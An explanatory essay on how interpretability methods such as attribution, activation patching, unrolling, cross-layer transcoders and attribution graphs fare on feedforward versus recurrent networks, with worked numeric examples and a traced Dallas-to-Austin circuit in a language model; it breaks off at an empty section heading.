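# How interpretability differs between feedforward and recurrent neural networks

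## What a loop changes in the computation to be explained

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the steps the trained program follows. Interpretability research tries to recover them, and how hard this is may depend on how the network is wired. Signals in a feedforward network run one way, from input to output, while a recurrent network feeds the result of one step back into the next.

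A loop has some definite consequences for the computation to be explained, and several of them appear even in a network small enough to work through by hand. The common view that feedforward networks are easier to explain, because an investigator can follow the computation forwards without returning to an earlier part, is hard to test in the abstract. Feedforward and recurrent networks usually differ in size, task and training as well as in wiring, and "explain" can mean several things.

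### One equation for each kind

In the plainest feedforward network, layer i computes

hᵢ = σ(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁)

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the vector (a list of numbers) that comes out of the layer below, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. σ is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. More generally, a feedforward network is one whose computation graph has a fixed number of steps from input to output and no cycles.

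The plainest recurrent network, or RNN, computes

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

where xₜ is the input that arrives at step t and hₜ is the hidden state, the vector that the network carries from one step to the next. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent*, contrast equations of these two forms. The difference that matters most is a missing index. Each feedforward layer has a matrix Wᵢ of its own and uses it once, while the recurrent W is the same at every step. LSTMs and GRUs, the recurrent networks that language researchers mostly used before 2017, add gates, which are learned multipliers that regulate how much of the old state survives and how much new input enters.

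The transformer, today's standard language-model architecture, is a less obvious case. It passes each token (a word or piece of a word) up a fixed stack of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each layer draw on results from earlier tokens. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) classes it as purely feedforward because activity only moves from shallow layers to deep ones. *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent* (Miller, 2018) puts it in neither class because it has no hidden state but also lacks the fixed window of recent inputs that Miller expected of a feedforward sequence model. By the definition above, Mozer and colleagues are right, but only within the production of a single token.

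### Loops over time, over depth and through text

Even a "purely feedforward" transformer language model runs in a loop when it generates text, because each token it produces is added to its input and all its layers run again. Current architectures differ in what they feed back and how often.

| Loop | What goes back in | How often | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | The hidden state | Once per input token | LSTM, GRU, Mamba |
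| Over depth | The intermediate state for the same token | Several times before a token comes out | Looped transformers such as Huginn and Ouro |
| Through text | The written token | Once per output token | Any transformer that generates text |

Mamba belongs to the state-space models, recurrent architectures that update their state by a linear rule whose coefficients may depend on the input. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that state-space models with linear updates can express no more than an ordinary transformer can, although some newer variants can express more.

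A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes a design that repeats a middle core between ordinary input and output layers. Training varies the number of passes through the core so that the same weights learn to work at many depths. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), developers trained Huginn and Ouro with such a loop from the start, while other projects convert an existing feedforward model. The extra passes give the model more computation per token, but Mozer and colleagues point out that they don't give it a memory it can update indefinitely as the text goes on. Each new version of a tracked fact still has to sit higher in the stack than the version it depends on, counting each pass as more layers, so looping raises the limit on updates without removing it.

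When a model writes out a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, a result from the deepest layers comes back as input to the shallowest. But the text can carry only limited information. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If each step outputs only whether the current number exceeds 1,000, the next step cannot work out the next number from those outputs and may have to start again from the beginning. A hidden state would have kept the numbers. Chain of thought avoids this problem by writing down the intermediate results it needs, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it an approximation of recurrence.

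Text is also the only loop whose contents a person can read directly. Opaque serial depth is the number of dependent steps between these readable points. The three loops can occur together, and a looped transformer that writes a chain of thought has two of them. Some experimental models, such as COCONUT, feed back an internal vector where an ordinary model would feed back a word. The vector can carry more information than a word, but a person can't read it directly.

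### What an explanation may be asked for

Someone seeking to explain a network may want to know which inputs mattered for a given output, where in the network a piece of information is, what algorithm the network runs, or what would happen if somebody changed part of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates research on why a model made a particular decision from research on how it solves a whole class of problems. A method that succeeds at one can fail at the other.

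Attribution divides an output among the inputs or internal parts that produced it. Many attribution methods use slopes, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a slope is sometimes a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from another run. In their example, an investigator gives the model "the capital of France is", inserts a value recorded on "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that value carried the difference between the two prompts. The test does not detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

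A probe is a simple classifier trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something we can name. Researchers rely heavily on this idea, although it has no satisfactory formal definition. A circuit is a small set of internal parts and connections that carry out an identifiable computation.

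The common method for finding circuits assumes that information flows one way. Researchers treat the network as a directed acyclic graph, in which the nodes are internal values and the arrows between them never lead back to where they began. They then use patching to discard the nodes that make no difference to the task. Attribution graphs are a related kind of diagram for a single answer. A recurrent network in its compact form contains loops, so researchers first have to redraw it with a separate copy of every unit for every step.

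Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability work has studied convolutional image networks, BERT-style text models, or GPT-style text models. None of these carries a hidden state over time or repeats a block over depth. If feedforward networks have been explained better so far, that is partly because researchers developed the tools on them.

### A recurrent network with one unit

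Suppose a network's state is a single number that starts at zero and follows the rule hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ. Inputs of 1, 2 and 3 produce states of 1, 2.9 and 5.61. The final state is the exact sum of a share from each input. The first input is multiplied by 0.9 twice and contributes 0.81, the second is multiplied by 0.9 once and contributes 1.8, and the third contributes 3. Each share depends only on its own input and that input's position, so changing one input does not affect the other shares.

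Attribution can be exact in a network with a loop. In *Input Switched Affine Networks*, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) built a full-sized recurrent architecture with no explicit nonlinearity, in which the current input selects which recurrent weights apply. They could calculate each input's exact linear contribution to a prediction and fully reverse-engineer the network's solution to a simple task. The architecture still performed reasonably on text modelling.

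The exact split doesn't settle the other questions, though. Inputs 2, 1.1 and 3 also end at 5.61, so nobody could recover the inputs from the final state alone. A probe for the first input would have to rely on which inputs are common. We know exactly what the first input contributed, but the state no longer holds it separately.

Adding a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero, makes the effect of the first input depend on later inputs. With the inputs 1, −2 and 3, the second step gives 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the final state is 3. It would also be 3 for any other first input up to about 2.2. If the second input is −0.5 instead, the second state is 0.4, the final state is 3.36, and the slope with respect to the first input is again 0.81.

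With the ReLU in place, two reasonable kinds of attribution also give different results. Slope times input attributes 0.81 of the final state's 3.36 to the first input. Setting that input to zero, however, lowers the final state by only 0.36, to 3, because the ReLU then sets the second state to zero. Patching gives a clearer result on the narrower question of how much of the difference between two runs a given state carries. Copying the second state, 0.4, from this run into the run with −2 raises the final state there from 3 to 3.36, so the second state carried the whole difference.

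None of this strictly needs a loop. A three-layer feedforward network with ReLUs would do the same if one input entered at each layer. A loop increases the number of times a ReLU can block an input's effect. The first input's effect has to pass through 99 further ReLUs to reach step 100, and in a network with one unit, a single closed ReLU erases it. In a wider network, the effect may have other routes around a closed unit.

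### Unrolling, and what it leaves out

Unrolling means drawing each step of a recurrent network as a separate layer. A ten-step run becomes a ten-layer feedforward graph whose layers all have the same weights. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) states the general result that any recurrent network run for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent. One could conclude that loops pose no special problem for interpretability, since any method that works on a feedforward graph will work on the unrolled one.

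At equal depth, a loop creates no extra paths to trace. Suppose an RNN has 16 units, each connected to all the others and to itself, and runs for ten steps. A signal from the first input can pass through any of the 16 units at each step on its way to the last state, which makes 16¹⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion. An ordinary feedforward network with ten layers of 16 units has the same number, and nobody follows them one by one in either case. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) treats an unrolled RNN as a feedforward network with shared weights and shows how to compute certain sums over all its paths efficiently, although the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Without nonlinearities, nine multiplications of a vector by a 16-by-16 matrix, or about 2,300 multiplications of single numbers, are enough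 to add up the effect of all 1.1 trillion paths.

The two networks generally differ in depth. The feedforward network has ten layers whatever input it receives, but the recurrent one unrolls into a thousand layers, with 16,000 unit values, when given a thousand inputs. A diagram of its ten-step run can't show for certain what happens at the eleventh step. In some recurrent networks, the length of the run also needs explaining. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an image classifier by Spoerer and colleagues that stops when its confidence passes a threshold, so it takes more steps on hard images than on easy ones. Transformers with loops are also harder to diagram. Mozer and colleagues note that a simple RNN unrolls in only one way, whereas a recurrent transformer can unroll in more than one because its layers, input positions and generation steps can be ordered differently.

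Trained recurrent networks may make little use of all this depth. Miller reports a theorem that if a recurrent model is stable, which roughly means that small disturbances cannot grow from step to step, then a feedforward model that sees only a limited number of recent inputs can approximate it well. In the linear one-unit network, for example, if no input is larger than 1, ignoring everything before the last 50 inputs changes the state by at most about 0.05. Miller and his co-workers also retrained language models on a standard benchmark with stability enforced. Perplexity, an error measure where lower is better, went from 146.7 to 143.5 for a plain RNN and from 92.3 to 95.1 for an LSTM, which Miller counts as no loss in performance. An explanation of stable networks like these in terms of recent inputs would miss very little.

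A fixed window of recent inputs would fail for a network that computes parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping the first digit flips the answer however long the string is, so no fixed window is long enough. The benchmark result comes from 2018 language models on text where recent words carry most of the information, and I would not extend it to networks trained on tasks that need exact memory.

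The shared weights matter at least as much as the depth. The ten-layer feedforward network has nine matrices connecting its layers, with 2,304 weights in total. The recurrent network reuses one matrix of 256 weights, so there is much less to understand if a single rule covers every step.

Each of those weights also does more. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the same weight can occur many times along one path through an RNN, which never happens in an ordinary feedforward or convolutional network, so that its effect compounds with the length of the sequence. Lower the 0.9 in the linear example to 0.8, and the first input's share of the third state falls from 0.81 to 0.64. Fifty steps after an input arrives, its remaining effect is about 360 times smaller than it would have been with 0.9. (The same compounding causes vanishing gradients, the fading of the training signal over long sequences.)

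Editing a recurrent weight changes every step at once. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) explains that weight sharing is specified on the unrolled graph. An investigator can undo the sharing there, for example by setting the factor 0.9 to zero at the second step only. If the final state then drops from 5.61 to 4.8, the link between the first and second states contributed 0.81. This is a valid measurement of one connection at one step, but no setting of the real network's single weight would produce that run, so it doesn't show what retraining or editing the network would do.

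Feedforward and recurrent networks are also less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte discuss experiments by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, a very deep feedforward design for image recognition. When Liao and Poggio forced different layers to have identical weights, which makes the network equivalent to a recurrent one, performance on vision benchmarks stayed similar.

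### Two opposed expectations

These facts have led to opposite expectations about which networks should be easier to understand. The expectations conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about tracing a particular run and the other is mostly about identifying the algorithm a network uses.

The pessimistic expectation is that recurrent computation is hard to trace because it spreads over units and time steps. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* argues that summaries of the weights or of average activity often miss the brief causal interactions that produce the behaviour. A unit that matters at step 3 may be idle at step 30. Remembering past inputs also puts pressure on the network's limited capacity. Networks with more features than neurons are known to store features as overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs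 under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a recurrent network must also remember the past. The number 5.61, which merges three inputs, is a crude example of the same pressure.

A computation spread over time can sometimes still be traced. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* describes a method that disables units during short windows and approximates the update at each step with a linear one. In an RNN trained to store values and switch them according to context, the method found a memory circuit that stayed stable when the context changed and a separate gating circuit that rearranged. An analysis that ignored time would have missed this difference. The method also recovered the correct circuits in synthetic tasks where they were known beforehand, which is encouraging, though such tasks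 are much simpler than language.

The optimistic expectation comes from how people write programs. A typical algorithm repeats a few lines and keeps its intermediate results in variables, and a recurrent network has the same form. To compute parity, for example, a loop needs only one bit of memory and a rule to flip that bit whenever a 1 arrives. Mozer and colleagues describe how a transformer that writes no intermediate text can instead compute the parity of pairs in its first layer, of groups of four in its second, and so on. Sixteen digits then take four layers. A person can understand either solution, but the loop's rule is shorter and works for strings of any length. The layered solution fails on strings too long for its number of layers, and a trained network may do something different in each layer.

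The best direct evidence for the optimistic side comes from *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Its system, MIPS, converts a trained RNN's hidden states into the states of a finite state machine (a device with a limited list of states and fixed rules for moving between them), searches for a formula that fits the rules, and writes the result as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to solve. A working program is about as complete an explanation as one can ask for. But these were small tasks, selected because an RNN can learn them, and MIPS still failed on 30 of them. A shared rule also does not guarantee uniform behaviour. In the one-unit network with the ReLU, the same rule passed the first input on when the second was −0.5 and blocked it when the second was −2.

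## Tracing one answer through a transformer's forward pass

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised something close to the whole sentence during training. Either would produce the same answer, so the output alone can't show which happened.

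*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the answer back through the model, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The model produces "Austin" in one forward pass, going through its layers once from first to last, so the computation contains no loop. The example is therefore a good test of how much one-way flow contributes to an explanation. Some steps of the method rely on one-way flow, but several of the method's worst problems are unrelated to loops.

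### Replacing neurons with features

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a vector at each position that accumulates these results from layer to layer. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a wiring diagram of neurons would be very hard to label.

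Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network whose units are features that stay off most of the time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders that each imitate the MLP of one layer. In the newer cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

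aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1,l) a₁ + D(2,l) a₂ + … + D(l,l) aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the matrix Eₗ extracts the features from it, and aₗ lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each matrix D(k,l) turns the features of layer k into a contribution to ŷₗ, the estimate of the MLP's output at layer l. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its estimates have a normalised error of 21.7%.

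Such errors add up if the replacement runs on its own. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the version with transcoder features and the original agreed on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part back as error nodes. Every internal value then matches the original, but the method doesn't explain where the content of an error node came from.

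The next step removes most of the remaining nonlinearity. How much each position reads from each earlier one (the attention pattern) depends on the input, and so does the number by which the model divides a vector to keep its size under control. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they had on the prompt. The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage and colleagues (2021) separated the part of an attention head that determines where it reads from the part that determines what it copies. The second part is linear. Once the first is fixed, a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs multiplies out into separate paths:

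(1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁

The 1 stands for the residual stream passing a layer unchanged. Information can reach the output directly, through either head, or through both. With 12 heads in each layer, this path expansion would have 13², or 169, terms.

The weight of an edge in an attribution graph is the sum of all such paths between two features, multiplied by the activity of the first. A feature's total input, before its threshold applies, is exactly the sum of its incoming edge weights. For one prompt, and for direct effects only, we can therefore divide a feature's input exactly among its sources, as we could in the one-unit recurrent network before we added a ReLU.

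### Where the order of layers matters

Little in the method so far requires a feedforward network. Someone could train a transcoder on an RNN's update, or freeze an LSTM's gates for one run. The cross-layer connections do assume that layers come in a fixed order, because a feature can contribute only to its own layer and later ones, but Ameisen and colleagues say that ordinary per-layer transcoders also give useful graphs.

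Order becomes important when an investigator wants a feature's total effect on the answer. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and cutting it down requires a measure of how much each node matters through every path. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each edge, scale the edges so that those entering any node sum to 1, and arrange them in a matrix A. The entries of A² then give the influence along paths of two edges, those of A³ along paths of three, and so on. Total influence is

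B = A + A² + A³ + …

In an attribution graph, every edge between features runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so no path can return to a node it has left. The transcoder for the 18-layer model has 17 layers of features, so a path from the prompt to the answer has at most 18 edges. Every power of A above the 18th is therefore zero, and the sum ends there.

A three-node example with invented numbers can show what a cycle would change. Suppose a Dallas feature supplies 0.8 of the input to a Texas feature and 0.2 of the input to an Austin feature, and the Texas feature supplies 0.5 of the Austin feature's input. Other nodes supply the rest. The direct path from Dallas to Austin contributes 0.2, and the path through Texas contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. No path is longer, so the total is exactly 0.6.

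If we add an edge from Austin back to Texas, a signal that reaches Austin can return to Texas and repeat the loop any number of times. Each pass around the loop multiplies the signal by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if the new edge has weight 0.2, or by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 if it has weight 3.

| Influence of Dallas on Austin | No feedback | Feedback of 0.2 | Feedback of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
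| After one turn | 0 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| After two turns | 0 | 0.006 | 1.35 |
| Total over all turns | 0.6 | 0.667 | No finite total |

With cycles, the sum converges only if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which roughly means that no signal grows as it circulates. Ameisen and colleagues compute B with the shortcut (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. In the last column, the sum diverges but the formula still gives −1.2, even though every path in the graph is positive. Anyone who didn't check the eigenvalues would get this meaningless answer with no warning. Unscaled effects can grow this way, but scaling the inputs to sum to 1 prevents it, and the sum then converges as long as some influence enters every loop from outside.

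Unrolling a recurrent network removes the cycles, so the sum again has a finite number of terms, but its value depends on how long the network ran. With feedback of 3, the tenth turn around the loop alone would contribute about 35, almost sixty times as much as the first arrival.

The researchers use the influence scores to prune the graph. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a 95% threshold. Other pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, and the researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

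### Testing the Texas step

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model and Haiku itself might work differently.

The researchers tested their graph by changing features inside Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and made the model answer with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features had little effect on the Texas features. The researchers then built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them California features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the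 California features in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is a form of activation patching, and it is better evidence than suppression. Suppressing an intermediate step could disrupt an answer for many reasons, but the swap produces Sacramento, the specific answer expected if the second step looks up the capital of whatever state the first step supplies.

One-way flow helps here too. The researchers hold the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer and then let the later layers run, so any change in those later layers results from the alteration. In a recurrent network, the effects would feed back into the altered features, and an investigator would also have to choose at which steps to hold those features fixed.

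The procedure tests the graph only loosely. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so the experiments mainly test effects further downstream. They usually alter several features at once, push them beyond their natural range, and choose the span of layers that gives the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

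The circuit doesn't seem unique to Haiku. *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It also replaces the slow hand-labelling with software that sorts the features of a set of capital-city prompts into 64 groups and describes them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the labelling of graphs from Google's Gemma-2-2B by having a language model write four or five variants of the prompt with different places or things. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also takes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

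### One graph for each pass

An attribution graph explains one output token. When a model writes more than that, the loop through text stays outside the diagram.

A poem shows the difficulty. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" traced the word back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Altering these features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined (a later section discusses a chess-playing network that also represents future moves). But the graph takes the earlier words of the second line as given, although Haiku wrote them too, so explaining how the planned rhyme influenced those words requires a new graph for each one.

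*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) works within this restriction. It builds a graph for each step of a written chain of thought and trains a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to image diffusion models, which also use a loop, starting from noise and running the same network repeatedly to remove it. The researchers made 80 graphs of each of two models, for 20 targets at four noise levels, so each graph covers a single pass through the network. They then disabled individual sources in the original models and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The median rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. These results are decent for a first attempt, but a graph of one pass can't show how earlier passes affect later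 ones, which is what the loop adds.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including Dallas, are successes, and they say that even in these cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A large network can therefore be hard to explain even when information flows through it in only one direction.

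Error nodes account for part of the gap. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 0.61 of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. The same graph scored 0.80 on a more lenient measure, the share of the input to each important node that comes from something other than an error. If every step loses a fifth to errors, two steps keep 0.64, which is close to the stricter score. By the same rough estimate, ten steps would keep only 0.11. I expect this to be a serious obstacle to tracing a recurrent network over a long run with similar tools.

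Sometimes the error nodes hide the important steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause.

Freezing attention causes a different kind of failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a transformer can complete it by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed. The attribution graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but it omits the key step, which is why the model attended to that word. Older methods could explain this case. The graphs have the same problem with multiple-choice questions. They trace the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but don't show how the model identified that option as correct.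 Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers wrongly about someone it has learned little about, an investigator has to know what kept the "unable to answer" features inactive.

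Where the graphs make predictions, they hold up moderately well over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the real model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

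### Transcoders that skip steps

The Dallas result depends on the graph showing the correct number of steps, and the main criticism from 2026 concerns this point. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that these transcoders tend to rewrite a multi-step computation as a set of single steps.

The researchers tested this on a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Each of the four neurons in its first layer detects one possible difference. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) equals 1 only when a is +1 and b is −1. The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so its single neuron is active only if both pairs differ. With enough pressure towards few active features, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but missed this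 two-step algorithm, because it used no second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give "true" and four more for pairs that match.

This happens because of the training objective. A feature can contribute to many layers, so an early feature can supply a later result directly, and the extra connection adds little to the training penalty. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. If one feature has two outputs of length 1 in different layers, their combined length is √2, about 1.41, whereas two separate features with one such output each would have a total of 2.

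*Unfaithful Circuits* also reports signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of those models. A reader of the online version objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The test seems fair, but someone who wants to know whether a model reasons or remembers also has reason to care whether the transcoder's steps match the model's.

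Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder version of the problem. For an analogy whose answer is Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read but hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer, which is about as close to a loop as a feedforward network can come.

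The evidence for the Texas step holds up fairly well against this criticism. A bias towards skipping intermediate steps would make Texas harder to find, yet it still appeared in the graph. Replacing Texas with California in the real model then confirmed the step. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a skipped step would look the same in the graph.

### The same task with different attention patterns

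Attribution graphs at least follow a signal through the whole network. Researchers have often inspected single parts instead, such as one head's attention pattern. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can mislead even in a small feedforward model.

The task was to continue strings of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one and pairs can't cross, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook solution keeps a list of open brackets, called a stack, and removes the most recent one when it is closed. Earlier researchers had seen transformers attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, which makes it look as if they use a stack.

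Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention, where each position gives equal weight to all earlier ones. The first layer labels each bracket with its type and nesting depth, and the second averages the labels. If the labels of a matching pair cancel, only unmatched brackets contribute to the average, and the rest of the network can use it to identify the deepest one. After "[()", for example, the round pair cancels and the square bracket remains. The attention pattern in such a model carries no information about the task.

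Ordinary training also produced widely varying patterns. On one test string, the patterns of models trained from 40 random starting points differed by an average of 2.20 when the models had information about token positions and 2.27 when they didn't. Completely random patterns would differ by 2.85. Yet all the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. Fixing the first layer to a simple design reduced the difference to 0.24, so constraining the architecture can make the solutions much more alike.

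Wen and colleagues proved a similar result for weights. A large random transformer can be pruned into two networks that compute different functions but share any one weight matrix an investigator chooses to look at. They say their results don't contradict research that reconstructs a whole circuit. But the results are relevant to the decision to freeze attention. An attribution graph of one of their bracket models would take the attention pattern as given without explaining how it arose, and that pattern may look nothing like another bracket model's.

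## Finding which early words moved an LSTM's prediction

In a transformer, attention can carry information from a word a hundred tokens back to the current position in a single layer. An LSTM reads one word at a time, and an early word can affect the prediction only through the hidden state, which the network updates at every later word. To find out which words led an LSTM to classify a film review as negative, an investigator has to trace each word's effect through every later update.

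The usual starting point is a saliency map, which scores the importance of each input. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input. In a recurrent network, this tends to underrate early inputs.

### One factor for every step

By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the output y with respect to the input at step t is

∂y/∂x(t) = ∂y/∂h(T) · J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(t+1) · ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

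Here T is the last step, and each J is a Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each part of one state changes each part of the next. An input 100 steps before the last step has 100 Jacobians in its product, and the last input has none. If each of the 100 Jacobians shrinks a change to 0.9 of its size, about 0.00003 of the change remains (0.9¹⁰⁰). If each multiplies it by 1.1, the change grows almost 14,000-fold.

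A feedforward network with 100 layers multiplies just as many matrices. But an image classifier takes in all its pixels at the first layer, so their products are equally long and a map can still rank them. A recurrent network takes in its inputs at different depths, so their products differ in length and the shrinkage distorts the comparison that the map is meant to show.

LSTMs have gates partly to limit this fading. Their memory is a cell c, which they update and read as follows:

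c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f multiplies the old cell, the input gate i multiplies the new content c̃, and the output gate o controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. All three lie between 0 and 1, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps values between −1 and 1. With the gates held fixed, a change in the cell shrinks by the factor f at each step. After 100 steps, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 37% of the change, while a gate of 0.9 leaves 0.003%. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) also trace the vanishing signal to the forget gate. They argue that gates can preserve enough information for accurate predictions without preserving enough slope for a useful saliency map.

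### A small slope with a large effect

An input can decide a network's answer even when the slope of the answer with respect to that input is almost zero, because slopes measure only the effect of tiny changes. For example, a single unit might start at zero and follow the rule h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + x(t)). If the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0, the state climbs to about 0.995 within four steps and stays there. If the first input is −1, the state settles at −0.995. The first input sets the sign of every later state, but the slope of the tenth state with respect to that input is less than a trillionth. This is because tanh is almost flat near its limits, so once the state has settled, each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.03.

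The unit reliably stores a yes-or-no fact because small disturbances barely change its state. Its tiny slope correctly measures the effect of small changes, but most people who look at a saliency map want to know what would have happened without the input. Setting the first input to zero tests this directly, and the state stays at 0.

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) describes a larger-scale test of this idea, which zeroes every input to a recurrent classifier before step 350, or every input after it, and measures accuracy with the weights unchanged. Early in training, the classifier relied on shortcuts in the first part of the sequence. It then shifted to relying on later steps, and eventually combined information from the whole sequence. Masking doesn't require slopes, but a sequence that is half zeros may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the lost accuracy could come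 from the unfamiliar input.

Another option is to multiply the weight matrices along the path from an input to the prediction. An input two steps before the end passes through the recurrent weights twice, so this product shows the routes it could take on any run. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) compares such a measure with the Jacobian, using a network that receives a signal at even steps and noise at odd ones. The Jacobian depends on the particular input and can be zero at steps with only noise, whereas the weights show a possible route even when a run doesn't use it.

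### Vanishing saliency in trained LSTMs

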